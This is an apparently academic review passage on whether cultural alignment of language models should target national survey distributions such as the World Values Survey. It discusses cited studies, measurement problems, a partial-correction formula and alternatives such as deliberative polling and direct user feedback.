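Auditing models' values requires comparable answers. Didenko and colleagues gave twenty models scenarios with two legitimate choices and found that the models kept roughly the same ranking across roles, topics, languages and sampling temperatures, even when their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident that one model leans more secular than another. Saying which country a model resembles is harder, because the national averages must also be comparable.

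Audits are even harder when people disagree. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared the actions that 25 models recommended in set scenarios with the actions people preferred. Gaps were large where people disagreed and, for most models, much smaller where people nearly all agreed. On a divided item, a few points of survey error can also change which side has the majority.

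Matching national distributions needs the most justification when an AI gives advice. The survey answers must measure people's values and not only what they report, those values must carry over to situations the survey didn't ask about, and the developer needs a reason to apply a national pattern to one person. Surveys provide evidence on the first requirement, weaker evidence on the second and none on the third.

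### What researchers claim for their targets

Researchers who build these methods rarely claim that matching is the right goal. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* calls its benchmark "descriptive rather than normative" and warns against treating survey answers as a social ideal. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* describes its comparison as a diagnostic tool rather than a prescribed target.

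In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) present DISCA, a method that uses WVS data to move a model's answers to crash dilemmas towards a country's preferences. Under the heading "Alignment is not legitimacy", they write that a close match doesn't show that a majority preference ought to govern a decision. They advise against using DISCA for decisions about individuals in health care, education or hiring, and say that a system should never infer a person's values from nationality.

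Agarwal and colleagues leave the question of contested values to others, but one of their own results already raises it. Tuning barely changed their models' scores on gender egalitarianism. They suggest that the models' existing safety training may have limited the change, and ask whether matching some countries more closely would be faithful representation or harmful bias.

These disclaimers are candid, but they are hard to reconcile with how the same papers introduce the problem. Dao-Sy and colleagues, for example, begin by calling a model aligned to one population "misaligned" for the others. That wording treats a population's preferences as a standard, a position they decline to defend later in the paper.

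Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) reject survey targets outright in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*. They argue that cultural alignment exists only in particular conversations, so it isn't a property of a model. They borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's example of a twitch and a wink, which are the same movement but mean different things. On this view, a respondent's 7 on a survey scale is closer to the movement than to its meaning, and more data won't supply the meaning. The three critics offer no experiment, however, and a developer who follows them still needs some way to notice that a model is wrong about a whole country.

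Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object that a culture can cut across the social groups that surveys use. Portuguese people, for example, love fado, the national style of song, whatever their education. They also say the survey approach implies that a model can handle one culture at most, but this is not true of a model like that of Cao and colleagues, which gives different answers when the prompt names different countries. Their point about groups is sounder, though it concerns shared customs more than the contested moral questions that developers use the WVS for.

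### More modest ways to use surveys

A developer can drop the weakest items before training. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* kept 101 questions after excluding those that mention local parties or institutions or ask for self-ratings such as life satisfaction. These rules remove some reference-group problems, but they don't test translation or invariance, and the list still contains an item on army rule that was mistranslated in several countries. Wightman and colleagues cite studies that found metric invariance for the short portrait questionnaire in the European Social Survey, but metric invariance isn't enough for comparing national averages. Strict screening would also leave few items, and might remove those on homosexuality and democracy, where users from different countries are likely to want different answers.

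**Treating targets as ranges.** Instead of training a model towards exactly 51%, a developer could penalise it only outside, say, 41% to 61%. A related approach is to move only part of the way. Dao-Sy and colleagues derive the best fraction of a correction to apply when the evidence for it is noisy. Adapted to surveys, it is

fraction = d² / (d² + s²)

where d is the true distance between the untuned model and the population, and s is the standard deviation of the survey's error. With s at 10 points, a model 30 points away should move 90% of the way to the survey figure, while one 5 points away should move only 20%. Ordinary KL training aims for 100% in both cases.

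Nobody knows d, however, and the formula assumes that errors average zero, which a shared bias doesn't. DISCA's results are also a reason for caution. It asks a model to answer as four personas, three of them age groups and one the whole country, and is meant to give part of its correction less weight when the personas disagree. That part proved tiny, and removing it slightly improved the average score on all seven models. DISCA brought every model closer to human preferences, by 3–24%, but giving it the wrong country's profile made the results only slightly worse on the two models tested this way.

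*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) uses a simpler range, the share of people on each side of an issue, instead of the full distribution. This removes the effect of extreme responding in the earlier example of countries A and B, where 30% chose 4 or 5 in both. It does not correct for a habit of agreeing, and it treats mild and strong opinions alike.

People from a country can judge a model's replies or write their own tests. Branco and colleagues had nine Portuguese students, aged 19 to 25, write candidate questions for a set of 327 that anyone raised in Portugal should be able to answer. A 70-billion-parameter model tuned for Portuguese got 39.8% right, compared with 25.7% for the general model it came from. But when the prompt told both to assume a Portuguese context, the general model did slightly better, with 63.3% against 60.9%. The test measures knowledge, and its rules exclude questions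 such as who is right about legalising abortion, so it can't replace a value survey. Orlowski and colleagues recommend feedback from diverse users and ethnographic study of real conversations. These methods could capture values, but they would be slow and their results would be hard to compare across countries.

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material and discusses an issue before answering. This should reduce opinions invented on the spot, but it is expensive, and the participants' answers no longer describe what the rest of the country thinks. Situated data, such as Re³Culture, are closer to what an assistant does, but Re³Culture covers only four Asian societies, and Yao and colleagues don't claim that it reproduces national distributions.

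Dao-Sy and colleagues say that a system should put a user's own stated preferences first, when it has them. An assistant could also report a survey result as a finding, with its date and wording, and let the user decide what to make of it. Asking users about their values has some of the same problems as surveys. They may describe their values by comparison with their neighbours, or hide them if they fear that someone will read the conversation. But unlike a WVS respondent from 2017, a user can correct a mistaken answer in the next message.
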